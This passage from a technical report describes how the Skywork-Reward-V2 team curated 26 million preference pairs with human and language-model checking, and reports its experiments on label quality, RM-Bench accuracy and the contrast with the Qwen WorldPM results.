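Some developers have tried to improve the labels while keeping the dataset large. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources, some labelled by people and many by language models. They kept 26 million after people checked a small part and software checked the rest.

Human annotators had to use a search engine on factual questions and have code run before judging it. They could consult language models but had to make the final decision themselves. Language models then labelled more pairs, mostly ones like those the reward model had got wrong, using similar human-checked pairs as examples. After eight rounds and about a million pairs, the team processed the remaining pairs without further human work. They kept a pair if the current reward model agreed with its label, and otherwise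 left the decision to language models.

In an experiment on an early version of the collection, with 16 million pairs, adding 12 million unchecked pairs gave a reward model no better than the one trained on the small starting set. With checked pairs, scores rose as the collection grew, and with about 290,000 of them the model outscored the best earlier open reward model.

Smaller experiments compared ways of checking. Filtering with language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3. The gain also depended on how people checked. In a separate comparison that started from a score of 71.0, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses, and so worked much as ordinary preference annotators do, added 0.4 points. Those who also had notes on what a good answer should contain added 1.1, and those who followed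 the full procedure, with search engines and other tools, added 3.2. The full procedure came close to producing clean labels in this report's sense.

Liu and colleagues' reward models were much better than earlier ones at ignoring style. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer is the more elaborate one, their model with 8 billion parameters was right 86.5% of the time, compared with 54% for the earlier open model with the best average score, which has 70 billion parameters. Their checks had indicated that some of the discarded pairs were labelled the wrong way round. When they reversed those labels and added the pairs to the training data, accuracy on the hardest part rose to 93.5%, and the average over seven tests rose from 85.8% to 88.6%.

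These are the developers' own measurements, and their checks can miss bad labels. Most of the 26 million pairs passed through the automatic stage, which keeps any label that matches the reward model's prediction. If the annotators, the original labellers and the language models share a bias toward the same kind of bad answer, the label passes every check. The team reduced that risk by requiring its annotators to look things up, but that works only for questions that can be researched.

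Liu and colleagues found that unchecked pairs don't help, which seems to contradict the Qwen team's gains from 15 million unchecked votes. They write that their result partly agrees with *WorldPM*, since forum data hadn't improved results on tests of taste there either. Two differences between the studies probably matter too. The Qwen pairs all came from one well-moderated site, whereas Liu and colleagues' unchecked pairs came from many datasets whose labels followed different standards. Liu and colleagues' reward models also had at most 8 billion parameters, and in the Qwen experiments a model of about that size improved on few of the tests with right answers.
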